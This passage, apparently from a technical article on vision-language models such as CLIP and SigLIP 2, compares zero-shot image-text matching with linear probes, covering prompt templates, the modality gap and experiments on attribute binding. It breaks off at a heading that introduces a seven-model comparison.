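Both classifiers are linear and use the same image vectors. If the text encoder had produced (0.98, −0.20, 0) for "one cat" and (0.98, 0.20, 0) for "two cats", matching would also have been right every time, without any change to the image encoder. Matching accuracy can therefore be low because the caption vectors point in unhelpful directions, even if the image vectors separate the answers perfectly.

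In the example, the span of the captions contains no information about the count. Zeng tested for a similar problem in CLIP's ViT-L/14 on 12 image collections. Zeng kept only the part of each image vector inside the span of the class names' text vectors, averaged these parts over the labelled images in each class, and assigned each new image to the class with the nearest average. This classifier was much more accurate than matching images with the text vectors, so the span usually contained enough information to distinguish the classes, but the text vectors were poorly placed within it.

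This problem is milder than the one with the cats, but most of the datasets have many more classes than a counting task has numbers. ImageNet's 1,000 class names span CLIP's whole embedding space, so nothing is lost. Four number captions span a much smaller part of it, so the result may not hold for them.

### Comparing matching with a probe on other vectors

Radford and colleagues trained their probes on CLIP's summary vector $u$, whereas matching uses $Pu$, its linear projection into the shared space. The comparison is still a reasonable one, because

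$$w_c\cdot (Pu) = (P^{\top}w_c)\cdot u$$

and scaling $Pu$ to length 1 multiplies all the scores by the same number. Every set of captions thus corresponds to a set of probe weights on $u$. The best possible linear probe on $u$ is at least as accurate as matching, and the accuracy of a probe with plenty of training data is a rough upper limit for matching, as Radford and colleagues argue.

This limit doesn't apply if the probe uses averaged patch vectors, as Chandhok and colleagues' probe did. CLIP's summary vector can contain information that the average lacks, so matching could in principle beat even the best probe trained on the average.

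### How wording changes the score

Class names make poor captions in many datasets. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and a text encoder given only "crane" cannot distinguish the two. In a dataset of pet photos, "boxer" is a breed of dog, but the word alone could also mean an athlete. One-word captions are also rare in CLIP's training data. Radford and colleagues found that using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare name raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points, and that averaging 80 templates added another 3.5. They also adapted the wording to particular tasks, for example by adding "a type of pet". Across 36 datasets, better wording and averaging together raised accuracy by almost 5 points, about as much as using four times the computing power.

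The gain from using more prompt templates differs between models. *Cluster-Aware Prompt Ensemble Learning for Few-Shot Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2025) reports that a smaller CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy rises from 66.9% with one template to 68.6% with 80.

*Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of the class names from that of the templates. ImageNet's original class names come from WordNet, a database of English words, and OpenAI later wrote clearer ones. With SigLIP 2, bare WordNet names gave 81.1%, bare OpenAI names gave 83.5%, and OpenAI names in seven averaged templates gave 85.0%, so better names contributed more than the templates. The same two changes took CLIP from 69.8% to 77.0% (reported in the appendix).

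Scores vary about as much between single templates. With the same improved names, SigLIP 2 scored 84.5% with "itap of a {class name}", where "itap" is internet shorthand for "I took a picture", and 79.9% with "a origami {class name}". The average of the templates scored higher than any single one, even though it included the origami template.

Some of these differences have little to do with meaning. For the class "polecat", the origami template matched the label for 84% of the images and the next best template for 52%, although the collection contains no origami polecats. Only 32% of the images labelled "polecat" show one, so the origami wording probably happened to suit the mislabelled images.

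Volkov and colleagues also calculated that SigLIP 2 would be 90.0% accurate with the best template for each class, chosen using the correct labels. This is not a zero-shot score, because selecting templates by their accuracy on labelled images is a form of training. But the 81.1% and 90.0% scores used the same image vectors, so the whole difference came from the text.

*Hyper3-CLIP* (2026) reports a more extreme case. On collections of foods, birds and flowers, its model averaged 42.1% with ordinary photo captions but only 3.3% with templates from earlier work, such as "food : {}." Two older models also improved with the captions, though the paper describes a collapse only for its own model. If tested only with the earlier templates, that model would have seemed hardly able to recognise these images.

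A matching score depends on both the model and the captions, so other captions would give a different probe-response gap. For established models, changing the captions usually shifts the score by a few points, which could account for a small gap but probably not for CLIP's 44.5-point gap in counting.

### What labelled images add

Volkov and colleagues also classified images without using any text. Their nearest-neighbour classifier finds the $k$ labelled images whose vectors are most similar to the new image's vector, and predicts the most common label among them. It has no weights to fit, but it searched the 1.28 million labelled images in ImageNet's training set.

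The table compares it with text matching on all of ImageNet's validation images and on a cleaner subset of about 73% of them, which excludes images where annotators disagreed about the correct label. OpenCLIP is an open-source reproduction of CLIP, and the table uses a larger version.

| Model | Text, all images | Neighbours, all images | Text, cleaner subset | Neighbours, cleaner subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
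| CLIP | 77.0% | 80.4% | 87.1% | 89.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 84.6% | 85.6% | 93.4% | 93.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | 85.1% | 86.6% | 93.0% | 93.1% |

On all images, the labelled examples add 3.4 points for CLIP and 1.5 for SigLIP 2. On the cleaner subset, the gain for SigLIP 2 almost disappears, and OpenCLIP does slightly better with text than with labelled examples. This may be partly because a classifier with labelled examples can learn how ImageNet is labelled, including the mistakes. For example, ImageNet's class for rams contains both domestic sheep and wild bighorn sheep, although bighorns have their own class. The images in the cleaner subset are also easier, which limits how large any difference can be.

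Image neighbours and text gave similar average accuracy but very different results on individual classes. For many classes SigLIP 2 was 30 to 50 points more accurate with image neighbours, and for many others it was that much more accurate with text. Text tended to be better when members of a class look very different, as wigs do. If one could always pick whichever classifier was right, with the best template or the best $k$ for each image, accuracy would be 95.6%. Each method therefore gets right a good part of what the other gets wrong, so matching is not simply a weaker version of classification by example.

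### How many images is a caption worth?

Radford and colleagues compared CLIP's matching with linear probes trained on a few labelled images per class. Averaged over 20 datasets, matching was as accurate as a probe trained on four images per class. They suggest that a caption specifies the class directly, whereas a single photo shows many things without indicating which one the label refers to.

Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, list published results for a smaller CLIP model, averaged over 11 collections. Matching scored 65.1%. Subtracting this from the probe's accuracy gives the probe-response gap for each number of training images:

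| Labelled images per class | Probe accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% | −19.3 |
| 2 | 58.0% | −7.1 |
| 4 | 68.0% | +2.9 |
| 8 | 74.5% | +9.4 |
| 16 | 78.8% | +13.7 |

The model and the test images are the same in every row, yet the gap runs from −19 to +14 points. With one training image per class, the probe gets many images wrong that CLIP's image-text matching gets right. The gap therefore depends partly on how much training data the probe had. Chandhok and colleagues trained their counting probes on thousands of images per count, so their data was far from scarce.

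Image-text matching equals the average performance of a probe trained on four images per class, but the break-even number varies widely between collections. Radford and colleagues estimated that it ranges from less than one image per class, for satellite pictures and for flowers, to 184, with a median of 5.4 and a mean of 20.8. On ImageNet, matching performed as well as a probe trained on 16 images per class.

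With SigLIP 2, a classifier seems to need many more images per class to equal text matching. The nearest-neighbour classifier of Volkov and colleagues reached 67.2% accuracy on ImageNet with 5 images per class, 80.9% with 50, 84.3% with 250 and 85.4% with 500. Text matching scored 85.1%, so the break-even point lies between 250 and 500 images per class.

The hundredfold gap between the SigLIP 2 and CLIP figures does not measure the relative value of their captions, because the datasets and classifiers differ. CLIP's figure of four is an average over 20 datasets, and on ImageNet alone it was 16. A probe learns which directions in the image vector matter for the task, while a nearest-neighbour classifier weights every direction equally and needs many more examples. With 10 images per class, the nearest-neighbour classifier reached only 73.4% on SigLIP 2 vectors. Tschannen and colleagues report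 82.5% for 10-shot classification with the same model, still below the 85.0% they report for matching.

Break-even numbers are also very unstable when accuracy is high, because each extra point then requires far more images. With bare WordNet names, SigLIP 2's accuracy of 81.1% would match the nearest-neighbour score at about 55 images per class. The same interpolation for 85.1% gives about 410. A change of wording that adds 4 points therefore multiplies the apparent value of a caption, measured in images, by more than seven.

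Bensaid and colleagues offer a definition that does not depend on a break-even point. In their model, the image vectors of a class scatter around a centre with variance $\sigma^2$, and the text vector is another imprecise indication of that centre, with variance $\tau^2$. The best estimate of the centre from $n$ images with average $\bar{x}$ and a text vector $t$ is

$$\hat{m} = \frac{n\,\bar{x} + \kappa\, t}{n + \kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

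The caption counts as $\kappa$ extra images. If the variance of individual images is four times that of the text, $\kappa$ is 4, and a caption should get as much weight as the average of four images.

They measured $\kappa$ by trying different values and keeping the one that gave the most accurate classifier. It was 4 for CLIP, SigLIP and a smaller SigLIP 2 model, and 8 for MetaCLIP and PE-Core, two contrastive models from Meta. It was 1 for DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, with a text component added later using 12 million captions. By this measure CLIP and SigLIP 2 captions are worth the same, so the figure of several hundred images probably reflects nearest-neighbour classification and ImageNet more than SigLIP 2's text encoder.

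Combining text and images can also work better than using either alone. With CLIP and one labelled image per class, a classifier that Bensaid and colleagues trained on both reached 71.1% accuracy, compared with 65.1% for text alone and 45.8% for a probe on images alone.

### Matching and probes across tasks

With full training sets, Radford and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between CLIP's matching accuracy and its probe accuracy across 27 image collections. Matching was mostly 10 to 25 points lower. It came within 3 points of the probe on only five collections, and on all five both scores were above 90%. Their individual results for CLIP's ViT-L/14 include these:

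| Task | Matching | Probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes (Food101) | 92.9% | 95.2% | 2.3 |
| Everyday objects and animals (ImageNet) | 75.3% | 83.9% | 8.6 |
| Number of objects in rendered scenes (CLEVR Counts) | 24.3% | 57.8% | 33.5 |
| Land use in satellite pictures (EuroSAT) | 59.9% | 98.2% | 38.3 |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 50.3% | 92.5% | 42.2 |

The correlation means that matching tends to do well on the tasks where the probe does well. Radford and colleagues take it as a sign that CLIP connects its image vectors to language fairly consistently. Some of the correlation must come from differences in task difficulty, since an easy dataset is easy for both classifiers. The correlation can also be high when the gap in accuracy is large, and would be 1 if matching scored exactly 20 points below the probe on every task.

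For a single task, one score is a poor guide to the other. The probe scores slightly higher on satellite pictures than on dishes, while matching scores 33 points lower on satellite pictures. Both scores are low on CLEVR Counts, which has eight possible answers. The probe's 57.8% there may understate what the vectors contain, because it had only 2,000 training images. Even so, CLIP's difficulty with counting here seems to come both from information that is hard to extract and from captions that fail to extract it.

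A probe's advantage over matching can also be specific to the dataset it was trained on. Radford and colleagues trained a probe on ImageNet with their best CLIP model, and it reached 85.4% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for matching. They then tested both classifiers on seven other datasets that show the same kinds of object in different circumstances. The probe did better on ImageNetV2, whose creators closely followed ImageNet's original procedure. It did 4.7 points worse than matching on drawings and other artistic renditions, 2.8 points worse on sketches, and slightly worse on average across the seven datasets.

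The captions were not fitted to ImageNet, so matching images to them cannot rely on regularities found only in that dataset. A probe trained on ImageNet can use those regularities, which may explain why its gain of 9.2 points did not carry over to other datasets, although Radford and colleagues were not confident of the cause. Testing a probe on held-out images from the dataset it was trained on would not reveal the problem, because those images share the same regularities.

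## Why matching can miss what a probe finds

Image-text matching can fail to use information in the image vectors for several reasons, and more than one may apply to the same task. Training may never have required the image and text vectors to align on a detail. The text encoder may not represent that detail, or the probe may use a vector that matching doesn't. Some researchers also point to the modality gap, a separation between CLIP's image vectors and its text vectors.

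### What the contrastive loss leaves out

The part of an image vector that is perpendicular to every text vector has no effect on matching, and its direction has no effect on the contrastive loss. Training therefore doesn't remove the information in this part or connect it to words, but a probe can still read it.

The loss may not reward a model for representing details even when captions mention them. For a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, most of the other captions in the batch will be about something else, such as dogs or kitchens. A model can find the right caption by checking for red, blue, cube and sphere, without representing which colour belongs to which object. It needs the pairing only if the batch also contains a caption like "a blue cube and a red sphere". Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*,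 suggest that this is why CLIP's matching is poor at binding attributes to objects.

Captions also omit much of what an image shows. *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) found that a significant share of the captions in MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photos with five captions each, left out at least one object in the picture. An omitted object does not improve the match between the image and its caption.

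*Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) compared CLIP models trained on the same photos with different captions. Synthetic captions that gave a complete and consistent list of the labelled objects produced a better model than human captions did. With a variant of CLIP designed to handle varied captions, human captions did about 2% better than synthetic ones. Human captions therefore seem to contain more useful information overall, but each one is incomplete, and different people mention different things.

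Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, also trace poor binding to the training data. They note that earlier work had not fully solved the problem by adding wrong captions written to resemble the correct ones or by changing the architecture.

### Captions that the text encoder barely distinguishes

Matching cannot work if the text encoder gives two candidate captions the same vector. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) looked for this problem in Winoground, whose 400 items each have two images and two captions with the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". CLIP picked the right caption for both images in 27.5% of the items, compared with 25% for guessing.

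Diwan and colleagues generated up to about two dozen paraphrases of each caption in a pair, then checked whether a linear classifier could separate the two sets without error. It succeeded in 3.5% of the tests on CLIP's layers, compared with 81% for LXMERT and 85% for UNITER, two older models that process image and text together.

The result for CLIP is weaker evidence than it looks, because the linear classifier also failed to separate random groups. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a linear classifier can usually separate any two groups of a few dozen points, even random ones. The paraphrase vectors were probably so close together that the classifier's penalty on large weights prevented a perfect separation. A more flexible classifier, tested on new items, did about 10 points better than guessing, so CLIP's text vectors contain some of the distinction.

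Even with separable captions, LXMERT scored only 17% on the caption test and UNITER only 32%. Diwan and colleagues therefore suspect that the main difficulty is relating text to images. For short captions about coloured objects, CLIP's text encoder does represent which colour belongs to which object. Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear probes on its text vectors, and the probes identified a given object's colour with at least 99% accuracy.

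### Vectors that matching never sees

Matching uses $Pu$, the projection of the summary vector $u$ into the shared space, and this projection can lose information. In ViT-L/14, $u$ has 1,024 numbers and the shared space has 768 dimensions, so $P$ maps at least 256 independent directions to zero. For any vector $n$ made up of these directions,

$$P(u+n) = Pu$$

A probe on the summary vector can tell $u$ from $u+n$, but matching cannot.

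Pooling the patch vectors into a summary vector can lose far more information, as it did for small targets in the SigLIP experiment by Michalkiewicz and colleagues.

Training the same probe on vectors from each stage would show where information becomes inaccessible. If the best linear probe fails in the shared space, no set of captions can do better. If the probe succeeds but matching fails, the cause must be the text vectors or how they relate to the image vectors. Part of CLIP's gap in counting could come from information lost on the way to the shared space. Such a loss can't explain the results of Koishigarina and colleagues, who probed the same shared-space vectors that matching uses.

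### The modality gap

CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space. The usual measure of this modality gap is the length of

$$g = \bar{x} - \bar{t}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average image vector and $\bar{t}$ the average text vector. This is a distance between vectors, unlike the probe-response gap. Eslami and de Melo (2024), in *Mitigate the Gap*, found an average cosine similarity of only about 0.22 between images and their own captions in a standard CLIP model, which is an angle of about 78 degrees.

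One explanation for the gap between image and text vectors is that randomly initialised encoders place them in two narrow, separate regions, which training never fully merges. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, tested whether a gap can form without this initial separation. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder, used two copies of the same image as each pair, and shifted the vectors so that the two sets overlapped at the start. They then trained on 2,048 images until the loss reached zero. The averages of the two sets ended up close together, but a linear classifier could still separate the sets perfectly. The contrastive loss had separated the vectors even though both encoders received the same images.

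Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, explain how a modality gap can persist when the loss is low. The loss approaches zero once every image is clearly closer to its own caption than to any other, even if that caption is far away. The gradient then vanishes too, so training stops pulling images and captions together. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training ends with the same offset between every image and its caption, at right angles to the differences among images and among captions. Researchers still dispute the cause of the gap. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews several other accounts, including one in which the geometry reflects different kinds of uncertainty in images and text.

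An offset does not have to affect matching. Adding the same vector $v$ to every text vector $t_c$ changes the dot products to

$$x\cdot(t_c+v) = x\cdot t_c + x\cdot v$$

and the last term is the same for every caption, so their order does not change. Rescaling the shifted vectors to length 1 can complicate this slightly.

Moving the two sets towards each other can do harm. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, analysed a common correction that subtracts $\alpha g$ from each image vector and adds it to each text vector:

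$$(x-\alpha g)\cdot(t_c+\alpha g) = x\cdot t_c + \alpha\, x\cdot g - \alpha\, g\cdot t_c - \alpha^2\lVert g\rVert^2$$

Apart from the original score $x\cdot t_c$, the only term that differs between captions is $-\alpha\, g\cdot t_c$, which gives each caption the same bonus or penalty for every image. Across 10 image collections, accuracy rose and then fell as $\alpha$ increased, even though the modality gap kept shrinking. When the correction was strong, classes with larger bonuses tended to attract more predictions (the average rank correlation was 0.74).

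A fixed bonus cannot add missing information about an image. In the earlier example with one and two cats, $g$ has no component along the coordinate that encodes the count, so the bonus would leave matching at 50%.

Evidence on whether a smaller modality gap helps real models is mixed. Fahim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with extra loss terms that reduced the gap, and its accuracy at classifying images by matching generally improved. But in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), the gap mostly shrank as the encoders grew, while zero-shot performance rose and fell. Chowers and colleagues found that shifting one set of vectors towards the other made answers less sensitive to small disturbances, including changes in wording, without reducing ordinary accuracy.

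Eslami and de Melo report both matching and probe accuracy, so their results are directly relevant to the probe-response gap. They trained an ordinary CLIP model and a variant, AlignCLIP, on the same 12 million captioned images. AlignCLIP's encoders share most of their weights, and its loss also pushes apart the vectors of dissimilar images. The average similarity between MSCOCO images and their captions was 0.47 for CLIP and 0.67 for AlignCLIP.

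| Image collection | Matching: CLIP → AlignCLIP | Probe: CLIP → AlignCLIP | Probe-response gap: CLIP → AlignCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 31.4% → 32.8% | 50.0% → 51.5% | 18.6 → 18.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photos) | 28.1% → 36.5% | 62.6% → 67.4% | 34.5 → 30.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 61.5% → 69.3% | 85.0% → 87.2% | 23.5 → 17.9 |
| Flowers | 18.0% → 18.8% | 71.5% → 76.8% | 53.5 → 58.0 |
| Cars | 11.6% → 11.8% | 42.2% → 45.6% | 30.6 → 33.8 |

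Probe accuracy and matching accuracy both rose on every collection, but the probe-response gap narrowed on two, widened on two and barely changed on ImageNet. The rise in probe accuracy means that AlignCLIP's image vectors also improved, so moving images and text closer together does not fully explain the better matching. An intermediate model with shared weights but without the extra loss raised the average similarity on MSCOCO to 0.62, yet its matching accuracy on CIFAR-10 was almost 5 points below CLIP's. The modality gap therefore does not seem to explain most of the probe-response gap.

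### Binding, a controlled case

Binding is a good test because two captions can contain the same words and differ only in which colour goes with which object. Koishigarina and colleagues used three synthetic datasets. CLEVR shows coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders. PUG:SPAR shows pairs of animals with unusual colours or textures, but the left animal is always blue or covered in grass and the right one is always red or made of stone, so a probe could use position as a shortcut. The researchers created the third dataset, PUG:SPARE, to remove this shortcut.

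In the matching task, CLIP chose between the right caption and one with the attributes swapped, so guessing would give 50%. Each probe was a linear classifier trained for one object, for example to predict the colour of the cube. The probes chose among eight colours, or four attributes in PUG:SPAR.

| Dataset | Matching | Image probe | Guessing level for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 56% | 96% | 12.5% |
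| PUG:SPAR | 51% | 99% | 25% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 95% | 12.5% |

The test scenes paired coloured objects that had each appeared in training, but never together. For example, a probe might have trained on a brown cube next to a blue sphere and then had to name the colour of a brown cube next to a red cylinder.

The guessing level is too low a standard for binding. A probe that could detect both colours, but not which object had which, would already do much better. In CLEVR, the two objects have the same colour in one eighth of the combinations, and in the rest the probe could pick one of the two colours at random. It would be right

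$$\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{7}{8}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} \approx 56\%$$

of the time.

As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained new encoders to encode which colours a CLEVR scene or caption contained, without linking the colours to objects. This is a "bag of words" representation, an unordered collection of features. Linear probes on these encoders predicted the colour of a given object correctly 66% of the time for images and 85% for text. Both scores are above 56%, so the control encoders probably kept some information about the pairing, which their training did not penalise. CLIP's score for images is still far higher, at 96%.

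Probes work less well on CLIP's image vectors when scenes are crowded. In CLEVR pictures with up to ten objects, accuracy fell gradually from about 90% to around 60% as the number of objects grew. The task also became harder, because a picture could contain several cubes and the probe had to name all their colours.

Koishigarina and colleagues also used a conjunctive search task, in which only a combination of features identifies the target. Each image contains green spheres and red cubes, and half of the images also contain one red sphere. Every image therefore contains both red objects and spheres. They trained a separate linear classifier for each number of objects, from 5 to 50, using 800 images per classifier. Accuracy stayed above 80% for up to 35 objects, both in CLEVR scenes and in a version with coloured letters. Matching images to captions with and without "a red sphere" did no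 better than guessing, nor did a classifier using features from an untrained CLIP encoder.

In principle, a linear classifier could solve this task without binding, by comparing the exact totals of red objects and cubes. The totals are equal unless the target is present, in which case there is one more red object than cubes. With 35 objects, the totals would have to be very accurate, so binding seems the more likely explanation.

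### Repairing the match with one matrix

If both encoders represent the pairing but in different directions, a linear map might be enough to align them. Koishigarina and colleagues tested this with a method they call LABCLIP. They ran all the images and captions through CLIP's frozen encoders and stored the vectors. They also stored vectors for captions with swapped attributes, such as "blue cube and red sphere" for "red cube and blue sphere". Then they replaced CLIP's usual score with

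$$s(x,t) = x\cdot(At)$$

where $x$ is the image vector, $t$ the text vector and $A$ a matrix of 768 by 768 numbers. They started with the identity matrix, which leaves the text vectors unchanged. At each training step, they scored a batch of images against their true captions and an equal number of swapped ones, and used the contrastive loss to adjust $A$ and nothing else in the encoders.

The table shows results on the test scenes. The last column gives results on a harder test, in which the model has to find the right caption among all those in the dataset.

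| Dataset | Two captions: CLIP → LABCLIP | All captions: CLIP → LABCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 58% → 95% | 36% → 93% |
| PUG:SPAR | 53% → 97% | 9% → 91% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% → 94% | 6% → 90% |

Fine-tuning all 428 million of CLIP's parameters brought the two-caption score to 100% on each dataset, but the 590,000 numbers in $A$ achieved most of the gain. This does not mean that the text encoder was at fault, because

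$$x\cdot(At) = (A^{\top}x)\cdot t$$

so one could just as well apply the matrix to the image vectors. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained a matrix on the image side, the scores were 98%, 99% and 96%.

They also compared the weights of probes trained on images with those of probes trained on text. If the two encoders used the same direction to represent "the cube is red", the weights would be similar. Their cosine similarity was only 0.20 for CLEVR, 0.18 for PUG:SPAR and 0.09 for PUG:SPARE. Multiplying the text vectors by $A$ raised it to 0.75, 0.78 and 0.65. The modality gap shrank on both animal datasets but grew slightly on CLEVR, so better binding did not require a smaller modality gap.

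For real photos, they trained a matrix for a smaller CLIP model on MSCOCO and tested it on the ARO and SugarCrepe benchmarks. The last column gives the results of training without the swapped captions.

| Test | CLIP | LABCLIP | Without swapped captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 63% | 69% | 64% |
| ARO, relations between objects | 63% | 82% | 59% |
| ARO, word order (Flickr photos) | 60% | 84% | 42% |
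| ARO, word order (MSCOCO photos) | 48% | 81% | 32% |
| SugarCrepe, added details | 73% | 81% | 83% |
| SugarCrepe, replaced words | 80% | 82% | 83% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped words | 62% | 74% | 69% |

The ARO attribute test comes closest to measuring binding, and LABCLIP gained only 6 points on it. LABCLIP gained most on the tests of word order, where the wrong captions are scrambled sentences such as "a dirt with a small road on a red moped". The training captions had been scrambled in a similar way, so $A$ could learn to penalise ungrammatical text without using the image. The term $m\cdot(At)$, where $m$ is the average image vector, gives each caption a score that is the same for every picture. SugarCrepe's swap test is better evidence because its wrong captions are fluent. LABCLIP gained 12 points on it, but more than half of that gain came without any swapped captions in training.

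On the synthetic datasets, by contrast, swapped captions made little difference. Without them, LABCLIP still scored 95% on CLEVR, 97% on PUG:SPAR and 90% on PUG:SPARE. All the captions in these datasets have the same form and differ only in their objects and attributes, so an ordinary batch already contains many similar captions, which is seldom true of photo captions. This fits the idea that contrastive training aligns a distinction across images and text only when matching the pairs in a batch depends on it.

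The repair lowered matching accuracy on ImageNet from 56% to 46% with the matrix trained on MSCOCO, and to 51% with one trained on three million web images. Koishigarina and colleagues nevertheless describe the loss on ordinary classification as slight. Probe accuracy stayed at 75% because the image vectors had not changed, so the probe-response gap on ImageNet grew from 19 to 29 points with the MSCOCO matrix.

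### Does the matrix reveal binding or teach it?

Since the encoders were frozen, $A$ could not add information about a picture or a caption, but it could learn separately for each phrase which direction in the image vectors goes with it. CLEVR has only 24 combinations of colour and shape, and a matrix of this size can map 24 independent text directions to any 24 image directions.

A stricter test leaves some coloured objects out of training, so that no training scene contains a brown cube, for example. On an earlier CLEVR dataset with such a split, LABCLIP scored 1.29%, and a fully fine-tuned CLIP scored 0.25%. When Koishigarina and colleagues reshuffled the same data so that every coloured object appeared in training, LABCLIP reached 94.3%. They correctly argue that the stricter split tests generalisation as well as binding. But if $A$ had captured a general correspondence between colours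 and shapes in images and in text, it should have worked for brown cubes too.

Pairings familiar from training may also inflate scores on real photos. *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* tested methods of this kind on nine CLIP models and found that accuracy on synthetic scenes fell steadily as the pairings became less familiar. In ARO's attribute test, 79.8% of the correct captions shared pairings with MSCOCO, compared with 41.8% of the swapped ones. A model trained on MSCOCO could therefore score higher by favoring pairings from its training data.

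LABCLIP is good evidence that both sets of vectors contain the pairing. But the correspondence between them seems to come largely from training $A$, and to hold only for the coloured objects in the training data. The same limit applies to the probes, which were also trained on examples of every coloured object.

### Scenes as sums of objects

In a later paper, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, offer an explanation for both the success of the probes and the failure of matching. They estimated a vector for each object by averaging the vectors of all scenes that contain it. A scene's vector turned out to be close to the sum of its object vectors:

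$$x \approx u_{\text{red cube}} + u_{\text{blue sphere}}$$

For PUG:SPARE, these sums explained 75% of the variation in CLIP's image vectors, or 84% if each object had a separate vector for each position. They explained about 90% of the variation in text vectors.

To check that the probes depend on these object vectors, Uselis and colleagues subtracted them and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy at recognising the objects in a scene fell from 96% to 1%. When they subtracted the vectors of randomly reassigned objects instead, accuracy was still 92%.

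A scene's vector can also be edited by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's. In CLEVR, when the two objects had no colour or shape in common, the result was closest to the intended scene's vector almost every time. When they shared a colour or shape, the edit succeeded only 38% of the time, so a sum of object vectors describes a scene's vector imperfectly.

Sums would explain why probes work on new combinations. For a probe with weights $w$,

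$$w\cdot x \approx w\cdot u_{\text{red cube}} + w\cdot u_{\text{blue sphere}}$$

so weights that detect a red cube in one scene also tend to work when the other object changes. The same reasoning applies to LABCLIP. If $A$ maps the text vector for "red cube" to the image vector for a red cube, it works for any scene with a red cube. It has no such mapping for a brown cube that was missing from training.

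Matching without $A$ requires the two encoders to build object vectors in compatible ways. The simplest rule would be to add a vector for the colour to a vector for the shape, but then a scene and its swapped version would be identical:

$$u_{\text{red}}+u_{\text{cube}}+u_{\text{blue}}+u_{\text{sphere}} = u_{\text{blue}}+u_{\text{cube}}+u_{\text{red}}+u_{\text{sphere}}$$

For PUG:SPARE, sums of this kind explained up to 71% of the variation in image vectors and 84% in text vectors. Information about the pairing has to be in the variation they leave unexplained, and matching can use it only if the unexplained parts of the image and text vectors correspond.

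Uselis and colleagues tested whether CLIP's object vectors follow a rule that extends to new objects. They trained small neural networks to predict a scene's vector from a list of its attributes, and held some objects out of training. They applied probes, trained on real CLIP vectors, to the predictions for scenes containing only held-out objects. On the best predictions for CLIP's image encoder, the probes were 97% accurate for individual attributes but only 17% accurate for whole objects. For the text encoder, the figures were 100% and 21%. Two other kinds of predictor did no better.

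Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP's rule for combining attributes into objects is too irregular for the image and text encoders to arrive at the same one. The lay summary of *How can embedding models bind concepts?* compares this to memorising each combination separately. The experiment is good evidence that the rule is hard to learn from examples, but there might still be a simple rule that these predictors could not find. The claim that this irregularity makes matching fail is also an inference, and the researchers state it cautiously.

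This type of model can learn regular rules. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of small encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes. With 400 possible objects, the encoders recognised new objects accurately after training on about half of them. With 125,000, accuracy on new objects rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share used in training increased from 30% to 40%. These results are a counterexample to *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025), which argues that a space like CLIP's cannot represent attributes and their bindings correctly at the same time.

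The successful encoders followed a simpler rule, which multiplied attribute vectors together as well as adding them. Products help, as $z_1z_2$ did in the earlier example of a cube and a sphere, because they depend on the combination of attributes and not just on each attribute separately. This rule did not fit CLIP. Most of these experiments used lists of attributes in place of images, but Uselis and colleagues found the same pattern with simple pictures of coloured squares.

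### How much an untrained encoder contains

The high probe scores are less impressive because an untrained model can also score well. In one test on PUG:SPARE, CLIP scored 98%, and "Random", which has CLIP's architecture but untrained weights, scored 90%.

The 90% and 98% are probe scores on sums of averaged object vectors, not on the vectors of actual images. Averaging over many scenes removes much of the variation due to backgrounds and the other object, which makes the objects easier to recognise. On the original image vectors, the untrained encoder scored 71%, while CLIP scored 96% in the main results and 88% in the appendix. The probe was counted as correct only if it ranked both coloured animals in the scene above all the absent ones, so guessing would almost never succeed.

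An untrained encoder therefore preserves much of the information about which animal has which colour, just as the untrained network described earlier preserved information about handwritten digits. The "Random" row in Koishigarina and colleagues' table of probe scores gives only the score expected from guessing, so it does not show how much of CLIP's 95% on PUG:SPARE came from training.

Some of what a probe reads from CLIP's image vectors may be information from the pixels that even an untrained encoder would preserve. There is little reason to expect the text encoder to represent such information in a matching way. The better evidence that CLIP learned something about binding is its lead of 17 to 25 points over the untrained encoder, along with the search task, where the untrained encoder did no better than guessing.

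## Probes and responses compared in seven models

The binding experiments mostly used CLIP, which answers by matching images with text. Chandhok and colleagues compared probe results with the models' answers in seven models, four of which write their answers as text. They tested CLIP, CoCa, ALBEF, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP (BLIP-2's design with instruction tuning added), LLaVA-1.5 and its successor, LLaVA-NEXT.

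The researchers took measurements at up to three points in each model: the image encoder's output, the output of the vision-language projection, and the response. At the first two points, they averaged all the vectors for an image and trained a linear probe on the average. For the four models that generate text, they checked the text of the response and also trained a probe on the average of the language decoder's output vectors. For CLIP, CoCa and ALBEF, they skipped the projection and took the response from similarity scores.

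### Tasks, prompts and scores

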